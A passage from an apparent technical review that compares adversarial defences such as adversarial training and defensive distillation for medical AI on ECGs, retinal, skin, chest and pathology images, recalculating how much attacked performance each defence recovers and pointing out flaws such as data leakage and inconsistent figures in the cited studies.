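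The 19% is thus a result for distillation without a high temperature, the main part of the method, and doesn't show that high-temperature distillation would also have recovered 19% on ECGs. A high temperature would probably have raised the white-box score, if only through gradient masking. At $T = 1$ the scores aren't inflated, so a stalled attack is unlikely to have contributed to the low result.

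The flaw in the data is more serious. To balance the classes, Shao and colleagues doubled the AF recordings and duplicated the noisy ones five times. They report splitting the data into training and test sets only afterwards, with 90% for training. If the split was random, each AF recording in the test set had a 90% chance of having its copy in the training set, and nearly every noisy test recording had at least one copy there. In total, the network would already have been trained on a little over a quarter of the test recordings, with their correct labels.

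This inflates the scores on clean recordings and may hide a drop caused by the defences. It probably also favours adversarial training under attack, because that network was trained on attacked versions of some of the test recordings. But the leak can't explain the whole difference between the defences. Adversarial training led distillation by nearly 30 points in the white-box test. Even if it had classified every leaked recording correctly and distillation had got every one wrong, which is implausible, the leak would account for about 26 to 28 of those points. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the 86% is probably too high for new patients.

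The attack may also have been weaker than the original. Han and colleagues changed 74% of the correct answers using the same data, network design and numbers of steps, while Shao and colleagues' SAP attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only about 51%. The duplicated recordings and differences in the code may partly explain the gap. As printed, Shao and colleagues' formula limits how far each step may move from the previous one, not how far the result may move from the clean recording.

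When Shao and colleagues raised the PGD limit from 5 to 25, the scores fell at first and then stayed level. The attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could not change any value by more than 20, and limits of 20 and 25 gave the same attack. The level score between those two limits is therefore not evidence that the network would resist a perturbation of 25.

More varied attacks would have settled some of these questions. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 checklist, under which researchers should use adaptive attacks, use several kinds of attack and verify that the attacks have converged. Shao and colleagues partly did all three. They rebuilt the attack for each defence, added the boundary attack and found that going beyond 10 smoothed steps changed little. They did not use AutoAttack or report restarts from random points. Both would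 probably have lowered the white-box scores of adversarial training and the combined method by at least a few points.

### ECG defences since 2022

Later ECG studies support adversarial training more than distillation, mostly because they don't test distillation. A limited search found no ECG study from 2025 or 2026 that tested distillation.

The closest match to the work of Shao and colleagues is *CPR*, a short preprint in which Jia and Liao (2025) tested several defences against SAP on PTB-XL, a larger public collection of 12-lead ECGs. The attack lowered the undefended network's F1 from 0.796 to 0.532. Adversarial training on the same kind of attack raised it to 0.712, recovering 68% of the loss, while F1 on clean ECGs barely changed, at 0.795. For AUROC, it recovered 73% of the loss. These shares are close to the 74% for F1 in the white-box test of Shao and colleagues, although the data,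 network and classes were different. Jia and Liao don't state whether they rebuilt the attack for each defence, so the match could be a coincidence.

Jia and Liao's own method, CPR, restricts the network to the parts of the trace that reflect the heartbeat's known shape. It scored 0.632 under attack, a share of 38%, as did randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of the input. A denoising defence scored 0.384, well below the score with no defence. They call adversarial training an "oracle" because it trained on the attack used in the test, and they argue that it takes too much computation, though only whoever trains the model has to do that computation.

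In the same preprint, Jia and Liao ran the undefended network on ECGs from a different collection, without any attack, and its F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.546. Moving the model to new data thus lowered F1 almost as much as SAP did on the original data, and such a move is far more likely than an attack in practice.

Han and colleagues warned in 2019 that adversarial training protects only against attacks its designers already know. Results from *SCAR*, by Jia and Liao, suggest that this depends on which attack the network trains on. They built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any patient's recording. It is smooth, reaches 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts (10 to 20 times the limit of Han and colleagues) and often makes a healthy trace look like a heart attack. Networks trained with PGD resisted it, with a reported robustness of 90.2%. Networks trained on the universal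 pattern had a robustness of only 2.98% against PGD, no better than the 4.1% of an undefended network.

This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that training on smooth perturbations also protected against PGD. The results probably differ because SAP computes a new perturbation for every recording, whereas a universal pattern is the same for all of them. A network can learn to ignore one fixed pattern without becoming less sensitive to anything else.

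The 90.2% should be read with caution. A third version, trained on both attacks, also had a robustness of 90.2% but a clean accuracy of only 71.2%, so robustness probably means the share of answers, right or wrong, that the attack failed to change. That makes it impossible to calculate a recovered share. *SCAR* also gives 90.2% as the share of successful attacks that ended in a false diagnosis of heart attack, and the repetition of one value for three different quantities may be an error.

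Other recent work changes which examples the network trains on. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) concerns children with congenital heart disease, for whom training data are scarce. Its method selects recordings near the boundary between classes, perturbs them only in ways that keep them looking like real ECGs, and trains the network on these together with the originals. Li and colleagues' method for skin images also treats borderline cases differently from the rest.

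Ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, raise the same problem as the transfer test. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) tested an ensemble whose networks can each receive a different range of frequencies, using PGD and SAP attacks on the PhysioNet 2017 recordings and a second ECG collection. Each attack targeted only one network, so the others faced a transfer attack. An attacker who knew about the ensemble would use the gradients of all its networks at once.

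## Eye, skin and chest images: adversarial training against different attacks

The cancer, brain tumour and ECG studies used different attacks and perturbation limits, so differences in the share of performance recovered are weak evidence about the defences themselves. The 2024 survey by Dong and colleagues includes a benchmark that partly avoids this problem. They trained one network with five versions of adversarial training and attacked each version at four perturbation limits, from 1/255 to 8/255 (one to eight brightness steps).

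The eye images are 1,200 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic retinopathy, and the skin images are 2,750 close-ups of lesions. Both tasks have a two-class version and a version with more classes. The network was a ResNet-18, a small standard image network. Even without an attack, its two-class accuracy was only 71.3% for eyes and 64.9% for skin. FGSM at 8/255 lowered these to 24.2% and 34.5%, and AutoAttack lowered them to 0% and 1.6%.

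The first of the five training methods is Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. TRADES adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's prediction. MART gives more weight to clean images the network misclassifies. HAT adds more strongly perturbed images, with labels from an ordinary network. MPAdvT, the only method designed for medical diagnosis, trains on multiple perturbations. The table gives two-class accuracy, with the recovered share in brackets.

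| Training | Eye, clean | Eye, AutoAttack 1/255 | Eye, AutoAttack 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, AutoAttack 1/255 | Skin, AutoAttack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 36.9% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 57.5% (76%) | 42.1% (59%) | 61.2% | 57.9% (75%) | 34.8% (52%) |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% (78%) | 25.4% (36%) | 62.3% | 58.0% (75%) | 18.9% (27%) |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% (71%) | 49.2% (69%) | 61.1% | 58.9% (79%) | 32.3% (48%) |
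| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% (78%) | 42.7% (60%) | 61.2% | 58.2% (76%) | 35.7% (54%) |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% (75%) | 20.0% (28%) | 68.6% | 63.2% (94%) | 22.3% (33%) |

In the benchmark, every method recovers at least 71% of the performance lost to the attack when pixel changes are limited to 1/255, or one brightness step. At a limit of 8/255, the methods recover 27% to 69%. Joel and colleagues recovered 73% to 91% on cancer images, but their limit was about half a brightness step. The benchmark results suggest that these shares would have been much lower at a larger limit.

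Even the recovered shares at 8/255 make the methods look better than they are. A network that ignored the image and always gave the more common of the two diagnoses would score at least 50% under any attack, which would count as a recovered share of at least 70% for eyes and 76% for skin. None of the five methods reaches those shares. MART comes closest on eyes, but its accuracy is only 55.0% on clean images and hardly changes with the limit, as one would expect if it gave nearly every eye the same diagnosis. Its accuracy does fall below 50% at 8/255, so it can't always be doing this.

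PGD training doesn't always recover a larger share of the lost accuracy when the attack is weaker. Under FGSM at 8/255, it recovered only 45% of the loss on eye images and 17% on skin images, less than under AutoAttack. FGSM's single long step overshoots, so the undefended network keeps some accuracy and the defence has less to recover. On the four-grade eye task, the undefended network's accuracy under FGSM even rose from 9.2% at 4/255 to 20.4% at 8/255.

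The scores after adversarial training look sound. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, lowered the PGD-trained network's score on two-class eye images to 43.8% at 8/255, and PGD lowered it to 43.3%. If the defence had only hidden the gradients, Square Attack should have lowered the score clearly more than PGD did.

Dong and colleagues measured the AUROC over 14 diseases on chest X-rays. PGD at 1/255 cut it from 0.710 to 0.233, and PGD training brought it back to 0.671, recovering 92% of the loss. At 4/255, training still recovered 69% of the loss, but the defended AUROC was 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. At 8/255, training recovered 40% of the loss, but the defended AUROC was 0.355, which means the network ranked patients with a disease below patients without it more often than not.

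Adversarial training restored more performance in segmentation than in diagnosis at the same perturbation limit. Against PGD at 8/255 targeting the Dice score, it recovered 75% of the lost performance for skin lesions and 83% for lungs on X-rays. It probably helps that lungs are large and look similar from patient to patient.

### Two classes or several

The same networks did worse with four grades of retinopathy or three types of skin lesion:

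| Training | Eye, clean | Eye, AutoAttack 1/255 | Eye, AutoAttack 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, AutoAttack 1/255 | Skin, AutoAttack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 46.7% | 45.8% (90%) | 28.3% (57%) | 52.0% | 47.9% (77%) | 20.9% (35%) |
| TRADES | 44.6% | 40.8% (79%) | 12.5% (25%) | 52.9% | 49.1% (79%) | 12.7% (21%) |
| MART | 42.5% | 42.5% (83%) | 36.7% (73%) | 49.6% | 45.5% (72%) | 14.0% (23%) |
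| MPAdvT | 47.3% | 46.1% (91%) | 29.8% (60%) | 52.8% | 49.1% (79%) | 22.5% (37%) |
| HAT | 46.7% | 42.5% (83%) | 1.7% (3%) | 57.1% | 50.7% (82%) | 12.5% (21%) |

An attack succeeds when any wrong class outscores the right one. With four classes, the attacker can cross the nearest of three boundaries, instead of the single boundary between two classes. Splitting a disease into grades also makes more changes count as errors. Changing a prediction from moderate to severe retinopathy is an error for a network that grades the disease, but not for one that only separates healthy from diseased eyes.

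At 8/255, the PGD-trained network kept 57% of its own clean accuracy on two skin classes and 40% on three. On eye images, it kept 72% on two classes and 61% on four grades. The share of lost accuracy that training recovered was nearly the same for both eye tasks, but only because the undefended network had lower clean accuracy on four grades and so lost less under attack.

Although more classes make a white-box attack easier, they make a transfer attack, where the attacker has no access to the network, harder. When Dong and colleagues built PGD images on a different network, MobileNetV2, and tested them on the undefended ResNet-18 at 8/255, accuracy on skin images fell to 21.2% with two classes but only to 38.5% with three. They suggest that the boundaries between several classes are more complicated and differ more between architectures.

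The ranking of the five methods is too unstable to guide a choice. When grading eye images into four classes, HAT scored 1.7% with ResNet-18, but 27.5% with the even lighter MobileNetV2 and 43.9% with a much larger network, where it was the best of the five. Something probably went wrong in the ResNet-18 run. MPAdvT led plain PGD training in every column of attacked accuracy at 8/255, but by less than two points, and two points is about five of the 240 eye images in the test set.

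### One pattern for every image

All the attacks in the benchmark compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal pattern, like the one Jia and Liao built for ECGs, needs no computation at the time of the attack. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) built such patterns for models that sort retinal scans into four classes, chest X-rays into two and skin lesions into seven. The retinal scans are cross-sections made with light (optical coherence tomography), not photographs.

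The attack starts with a blank pattern $\rho$, takes the training images in random order, adds a small FGSM perturbation for each and keeps the total size of the pattern under a limit. The limit was 4% of the size of an average image for X-rays and skin and 6% for retinal scans. The team measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images for which the pattern changes the predicted class $C$:

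$$R_f = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[C(x) \neq C(x+\rho)\right].$$

For the defence, they built ten patterns against the network, added a randomly chosen one to half of the training images and trained for five more passes through the data. They then ran a white-box test by building a new pattern against the retrained network and measuring its fooling rate. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

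| Images | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 82.1% |

Clean accuracy didn't fall. The result for retinal scans is good, although most of the remaining errors are on healthy retinas, about 40% of which the network still labelled as diabetic swelling. Healthy retinas make up a quarter of the test images, so they account for about 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points of error.

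The chest result is much worse than it looks. The test set has 270 normal X-rays and 270 with pneumonia, and the network classified 97.6% of them correctly before any attack. If an attack pattern made it call every image normal, the prediction would change only for the roughly 270 images it had called pneumonia, giving a fooling rate of about 50%. Hirano and colleagues found that the retrained network did call most attacked images normal. Two undefended networks of an older design, VGG16 and VGG19, already had fooling rates of about 50% because they also put most images in one class.

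Before retraining, the attack pattern reversed most of the network's answers, leaving its accuracy at about 16% to 21%. Retraining raised accuracy under attack by roughly 35 percentage points, recovering more than 40% of the accuracy lost. But the retrained network called nearly every image normal and so missed nearly all the pneumonia cases, which means the gain does not help those patients.

On skin lesions, the class into which the attack pushed most of the images changed from round to round. It was a precancerous condition or a benign growth in one round and melanoma in another. The network seems to have learned to resist the current patterns, but the next pattern caused errors of a different kind. Hirano and colleagues suspect that the unbalanced data contributed. Two thirds of the training images were ordinary moles, so pushing every image into a rare class changes nearly every prediction.

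Retraining worked better against patterns designed to push images into one chosen class. For retinal scans and X-rays, the share of images assigned to that class fell from about 95% to about its normal level. About 30% of skin images were still classified as melanoma, compared with 10% without an attack. However, the limit for X-rays and skin images was half as large in this test, which may explain part of the improvement.

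Hirano and colleagues did not report whether their retrained networks also resisted PGD. Jia and Liao found that training ECG models on a universal pattern did not protect them against PGD.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, trained on an attack that has nothing to do with gradients. Any digital image equals a weighted sum of fixed patterns that run from coarse to fine, and the weights are called moments. The attack keeps the moments up to order $K$ and drops the rest:

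$$\hat{f}(u,v) = \sum_{p=0}^{K}\sum_{q=0}^{K} M_{pq}\, B_{pq}(u,v),$$

where $M_{pq}$ is the moment for pattern $B_{pq}$ and $u$ and $v$ are the pixel's position. A smaller $K$ removes more detail. The attacker needs no access to the network and sets no perturbation limit, so the result is closer to a blurred image than to an adversarial example in the usual sense.

On chest X-rays, keeping orders up to 80 still lowered MobileNetV2 from 97.8% to 56.2%. Maliamanis and colleagues argue that the fine detail contains nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They argue that a network trained without these features should resist other attacks as well.

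They tested this with MobileNetV2 on microscope images of tissue in four categories. They trained one version on images cut off at orders from 20 to 200, and another only on the milder cuts from 100 to 200.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on orders 20–200 | Trained on orders 100–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 88.3% | 81.6% |
| Moments up to order 100 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 60.0% | 88.3% | 58.3% |
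| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 60.0% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 30.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.2 | 51.7% | 60.0% | 36.3% |

The wider range recovered 87% of the loss under PGD at 0.1 and 52% at 0.3. The narrower range recovered 40% and 9%, and made the network perform worse under the strongest Square Attack. Protection against another attack thus seems to depend heavily on how severe the training examples are, even when they all come from the same family.

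This evidence is limited. The test set had only 60 images, so each one changes the score by 1.7 percentage points, and a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. (The 36.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images and is probably a misprint.) There were only 280 training images, so the extra copies may have helped just by enlarging the set, which would also explain the higher score on clean images. The most important limitation is that Maliamanis and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD as transfer attacks, from networks trained on unrelated data, so their results don't show that removing fine detail protects a network from an attacker who can use its gradients.

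### ConvNeXt against smaller networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) compared five architectures on benign and malignant skin lesions. After adversarial training, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, kept about 74% accuracy under what they call AutoAttack. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, which were built for efficiency, kept 0.15% and 7.4%. The researchers credit ConvNeXt's large filters and transformer-style blocks, and recommend choosing clinical models by architecture.

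| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | AUROC, clean, defended | FGSM, defended | PGD, defended | "AutoAttack", defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 0.452 | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 0.673 | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 0.889 | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 0.393 | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
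| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 0.920 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

ConvNeXt's results are plausible. It lost about 5 points on clean images, its score falls as the attacks get stronger, and its recovered share is 81%. However, Neethunath and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four parts, one gradient attack and Square Attack. The missing parts would probably not change ConvNeXt's score much, because in the benchmark of Dong and colleagues, the full set lowered the scores of PGD-trained networks by 0.3 to 4.2 points more than PGD alone did at 8/255.

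In the other rows, three of the four rival networks scored higher under FGSM than on clean images, and ResNet50 did so even under PGD, although both attacks are meant to lower the score. After adversarial training, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 also had a clean AUROC below 0.5, which means that they ranked benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones. These results show that the networks' training or testing had failed, not just that the networks were fragile.

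One possible cause is batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network using averages recorded during training. If the training images were all attacked, the averages won't fit clean ones. The four models compared with ConvNeXt normally use this step, while ConvNeXt uses a different rescaling step that needs no recorded averages. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work that kept separate averages for clean and attacked images and avoided the loss of clean accuracy. Neethunath and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the gap comes from one component that could be replaced.

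All five networks were trained at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and attacked at 4/255. ConvNeXt withstood the larger attacks, but this doesn't show that the other networks can't be defended. In the benchmark, MobileNetV2 trained with PGD at 8/255 kept 23.2% on three skin classes under the full AutoAttack at 8/255. That score is poor but far above 0.15%, even though the task was harder and the attack limit twice as large. The December report therefore supports the claim that ConvNeXt can be defended well at a small limit, but its ranking of architectures rests on single runs of networks that mostly failed to train properly.

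### Transformers and foundation models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas a convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods. Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, compared one with two convolutional networks on photographs of five skin conditions:

| Network | Clean | PGD, undefended | PGD, adversarially trained | Recovered share |
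|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% | 93% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% | 48% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% | 95% |

Sadik and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable but easier to repair. But they describe building the attack on the transformer and studying how it transfers to the other two models. If the table reflects that procedure, the transformer faced a white-box attack and the others a transfer attack, which would explain its larger drop even if it is no more vulnerable. They also give no perturbation limit and don't say whether they rebuilt the attack for the retrained networks. Under those conditions, a share of 93% shows little more than that adversarial training can work on a transformer.

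Foundation models are large networks that learn from a broad collection of images and then serve as the base for many tasks, so an attack on one could affect many clinical tools. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one such model, UNI2-h, to build a single noise pattern, which they added to images of bowel tissue. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.3%. The same pattern lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath, although the attack had used neither model's gradients.

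In 2021, Hirano and colleagues found that universal patterns barely transferred between architectures on retinal scans and X-rays, with fooling rates of about 2% and 10%. To make patterns transfer, the newer attack hides random parts of the image and drops some of the model's internal connections while computing the pattern, so that it doesn't rely on the quirks of one model. The attack was weaker on tissue images from a different collection, where accuracy fell by about 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest using such patterns for adversarial training, but the 2021 results on skin lesions are a reason not to expect too much from that.

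Dong and colleagues tried adversarial training on a foundation model, a transformer that links chest X-rays to written reports. They fine-tuned it on one hospital collection and tested it on three unseen ones. With the best of three methods, PGD lowered the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.694 on the first collection, from 0.702 to 0.541 on the second and from 0.627 to 0.505 on the third. Their claim that robustness carries over well to new data seems fair for the first collection, but on the other two the attacked model performed close to chance. They give no attacked scores for the undefended model, so we can't calculate how much of the lost performance the training recovered.

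The best recent figures come from *SafeMed-R1* (2025), a model that answers questions about medical images. With ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to about 25% under PGD. With adversarial fine-tuning, a version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 91.5% on clean images and 84.5% under attack. The recovered share is at least 79%, the value if the ordinary model had scored 100% on clean images. The reasoning version also held up better than one that answers directly. Writing out the reasoning may make the model more robust, or it may only make useful gradients harder for PGD to compute, in which case an adaptive attack would do more damage.

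Attacks on such models are also improving. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer attack that leads a range of medical vision-language models to wrong but plausible diagnoses across six kinds of image. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests models against 40 types of ordinary image degradation instead of optimised attacks. In its tests, models adapted with LoRA, which needs less computing because it trains only a small set of added parameters, lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned ones. Hospitals with modest computing budgets are likely to prefer LoRA, so it would be useful to know whether it also weakens adversarial fine-tuning.

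## Recent comparative tests on skin lesions and mixed clinical data

Dong and colleagues report the accuracies needed to calculate a recovered share for most of their benchmark. Three other recent studies test defences on clinical data, but a recovered share is much harder to calculate from their headline figures.

### A 58% cut in attack success

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, trained a ResNet-50 on five types of skin lesion from ISIC 2020, a public collection of more than 33,000 close-up photographs. They report the following:

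| Defence | Effect on attacks | Clean accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate down 58% | Down 12% | Training takes 1.8 times as long |
| Defensive distillation | Success rate down 38%, less against PGD | Not stated | Predictions take 15% longer |
| Adversarial training plus image filtering | 72% of attacked images "blocked" | Down 3% | Not stated |

These figures rank the defences in the same order as the ECG results of Shao and colleagues, where adversarial training also beat distillation, but it is unclear which experiment produced them. The methods section describes Nightshade, a tool that poisons training images and was built to disrupt text-to-image generators. The charts compare a network trained on clean images with one trained on poisoned images. But the defence figures refer to evasion attacks on a trained model, and the paper describes no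 such test. It reports no perturbation limit, accuracy under attack or repeated runs.

Gerhart and Iyangar also report that defensive distillation slowed predictions by 15%, although the original method doesn't slow them down. They attribute the slowdown to added model complexity and temperature scaling, which suggests that they used a different version of the method. They don't state the temperature they used.

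The filtering defense combines adversarial training with JPEG compression, a median filter and a denoising step. Gerhart and Iyangar write that the defense preserved 89% of the original clean accuracy, "just a 3% drop". Keeping 89% of the original would be an 11% drop, so they probably mean that accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. "Blocked" could mean either that the network classified 72% of attacked images correctly or that the attack's success rate fell by 72%.

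JPEG compression also rounds values, which leaves little useful gradient for a gradient attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise attacking the whole defence end to end and using a smooth approximation for any step like this one. If Gerhart and Iyangar built their attacks on the network without the filters, the 72% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about them.

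### From attack success to recovered share

An attack's success rate is usually the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define it this way and derive the attacked accuracy from it. With $C$ for clean accuracy and $S$ for the success rate,

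$$\text{attacked accuracy} = C\,(1 - S).$$

Let the subscript 0 stand for the undefended model and 1 for the defended one. The recovered share is then

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{C_1(1-S_1) - C_0(1-S_0)}{C_0\,S_0}.$$

If the defence leaves clean accuracy unchanged, this simplifies to $(S_0 - S_1)/S_0$, which is the relative cut in the success rate. A 58% cut would then be a recovered share of 58%. But adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 12%, and the size of that effect depends on how often the attack succeeded in the first place. Gerhart and Iyangar don't report this. The table tries four values, assuming that clean accuracy fell from 90% to 78%:

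| Success rate, undefended | Success rate after a 58% cut | Attacked accuracy, undefended | Attacked accuracy, defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 45.2% | 50% |
| 80% | 33.6% | 18.0% | 51.8% | 47% |
| 40% | 16.8% | 54.0% | 64.9% | 30% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 72.0% | 71.4% | −3% |

In the last row, the attack succeeds less than half as often against the defended model as against the undefended one, yet the defended model gets fewer attacked images right. This is because its extra mistakes on clean images outnumber the mistakes it avoids by resisting the attack.

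The same calculation could reverse the ranking of the two defences. If distillation did not reduce clean accuracy, its 38% cut would give a recovered share of 38%. That is higher than adversarial training's 30% if the undefended success rate was 40%, but lower than its 47% if the rate was 80%.

This assumes that 58% is a relative reduction. If the success rate instead fell by 58 percentage points, for example from 80% to 22%, the recovered share would be 60%, and it could reach 77% with other starting values.

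The results also depend on how attack success is defined. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates the success rate over all test images, not just those the model first classified correctly, so the rate equals 100% minus attacked accuracy. By that definition, an attack that leaves an undefended model with 18% accuracy has a success rate of 82%. A relative cut of 58% lowers this rate to 34%, so attacked accuracy rises to 66%, and the recovered share is also 66%.

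*RobustBlack* (2024) points out that attacked accuracy depends on a model's clean accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare the robustness of models whose clean accuracy differs. This is a good reason to report attack success rates. But a clinic needs to know how many patients get the right answer, which can't be calculated from a success rate without the clean accuracy.

### A gain measured from the wrong starting point

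*Adversarial Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Soberano and Condes, 2025) reports results for medical images, ECGs and clinical notes. According to the abstract, attacks reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 40%, and adversarial training improved accuracy by 14%. These two results come from different comparisons, so they can't be combined to calculate how much of the lost accuracy adversarial training recovered.

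The fall to 40% is the result of JSMA, the attack that changes a few input values a lot, on the image classifier. The 14% comes from a table of defences that names neither a model nor an attack:

| Defence | Before attack | Under attack | After defence | Reported gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75% | 62% | 89% | 14 | 208% |
| Gradient masking | 78% | 65% | 85% | 7 | 154% |
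| Randomised smoothing | 73% | 59% | 88% | 15 | 207% |
| Limits on the model's sensitivity | 80% | 68% | 90% | 10 | 183% |

Soberano and Condes measured the gains in percentage points from the accuracy before the attack. Adversarial training gained 27 points over the accuracy under attack. Every recovered share is above 150%, so each defended model would have done much better under attack than the undefended model did without an attack. This could be because the "after defence" column shows accuracy on clean inputs. But Soberano and Condes write in their discussion that no defence fully restored the original sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model clears), which is hard to reconcile with any reading of this table. The accuracy before the attack also differs from row to row, although all four defences should start from the same undefended model.

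The ECG figures conflict as well. In the text, PGD lowers the ECG model's accuracy by 42%, but the table of attacks lists 26% for that model and 42% for the image classifier. The figure in the text may have been taken from the wrong row, although it has a separate confidence interval of 40.1% to 43.8%. For clinical notes, the abstract reports a 30% decline under FGSM, while the table lists 16%.

The figures in that table are labelled success rates, but at least one is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The image classifier's rate under JSMA is 52%, which is the difference between its accuracy before the attack (92%) and during it (40%). As a share of the images it classified correctly before the attack, the rate would be 57%.

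Soberano and Condes ran five trials and reported small p-values throughout, but these can't show which of two conflicting numbers is right. They also acknowledged that the study rests mainly on theoretical models and "simulated success rates" instead of real patient data. The results are therefore not usable evidence of how much performance adversarial training restores. The study didn't test distillation.

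### Small images and a smaller student

*Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, by Yenumala, Zhang and Lo, reports accuracies, which the other two studies do not. Its record in the US National Science Foundation's repository has no publication date, but the paper probably comes from the IEEE's Big Data conference in Washington in December 2024.

They fine-tuned three networks on four collections of tiny medical images, 28 pixels on a side: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays for pneumonia, skin lesions and retinal scans. For adversarial training, they trained each network further on FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested only with FGSM, a weak attack, at limits from 0.001 to 0.005. The largest is just over one brightness step. These are the results at 0.005:

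| Images | Network | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | DenseNet121 | 84.0% | 38.5% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 45% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 78.9% | 44.9% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 87% |
| Chest | DenseNet121 | 88.6% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 64.1% | 29% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 84.3% | 50.6% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 34% |
| | ResNet50 | 86.7% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 74.8% | 25% |
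| Skin | DenseNet121 | 72.8% | 51.1% | 72.9% | 63.4% | 57% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 68.1% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 83% |
| | ResNet50 | 71.8% | 57.1% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 73% |
| Retina | DenseNet121 | 77.8% | 34.4% | 75.3% | 58.1% | 55% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 69.3% | 29.5% | 61.8% | 48.5% | 48% |

The two highest shares are the least trustworthy. Both belong to MobileNetV2, which after adversarial training scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. In the breast training set, 399 of the 546 images are normal or benign. If the test set has the same mix, a network that called every image benign would score about 73% under any attack, close to the defended network's 72% to 75%. The skin collection has the same problem, because about two thirds of its images show ordinary moles.

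The chest results show that a defence recovers less of the lost accuracy under weak attacks when it also lowers accuracy on clean images. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, FGSM lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 4 points, and adversarial training recovered 8% of that loss. At 0.005, it recovered 25%. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points, which offsets a larger share of the recovery when the attack causes a small loss.

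Distillation appears to do far better. The distilled network scored 78.7% on clean retinal scans and 77.1% under attack, a recovered share of 99%. On skin lesions, it scored 69.0% on clean images and 68.7% under attack, a recovered share of 81%. Yenumala and colleagues call the method both defensive distillation and knowledge distillation, but it is closer to ordinary knowledge distillation, because the student network is smaller than its DenseNet121 teacher and has a different design, and the paper gives no temperature.

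The skin score is only slightly above the two thirds that a network would get by labelling every image a mole. The retinal score is more impressive, but distillation may not be the cause. Yenumala and colleagues compared the small network with its teacher, so the small network might have resisted the attack just as well after ordinary training. They could have checked this by training the same small network on the correct labels.

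It is also unclear whether they rebuilt the attack for the defended networks. They describe making the attacked test sets before applying the defences, then testing the defended networks on "the clean and perturbed data". If they reused those sets, the small network faced only a transfer attack from a network with a different design, so a loss of 1.6 points would not be surprising.

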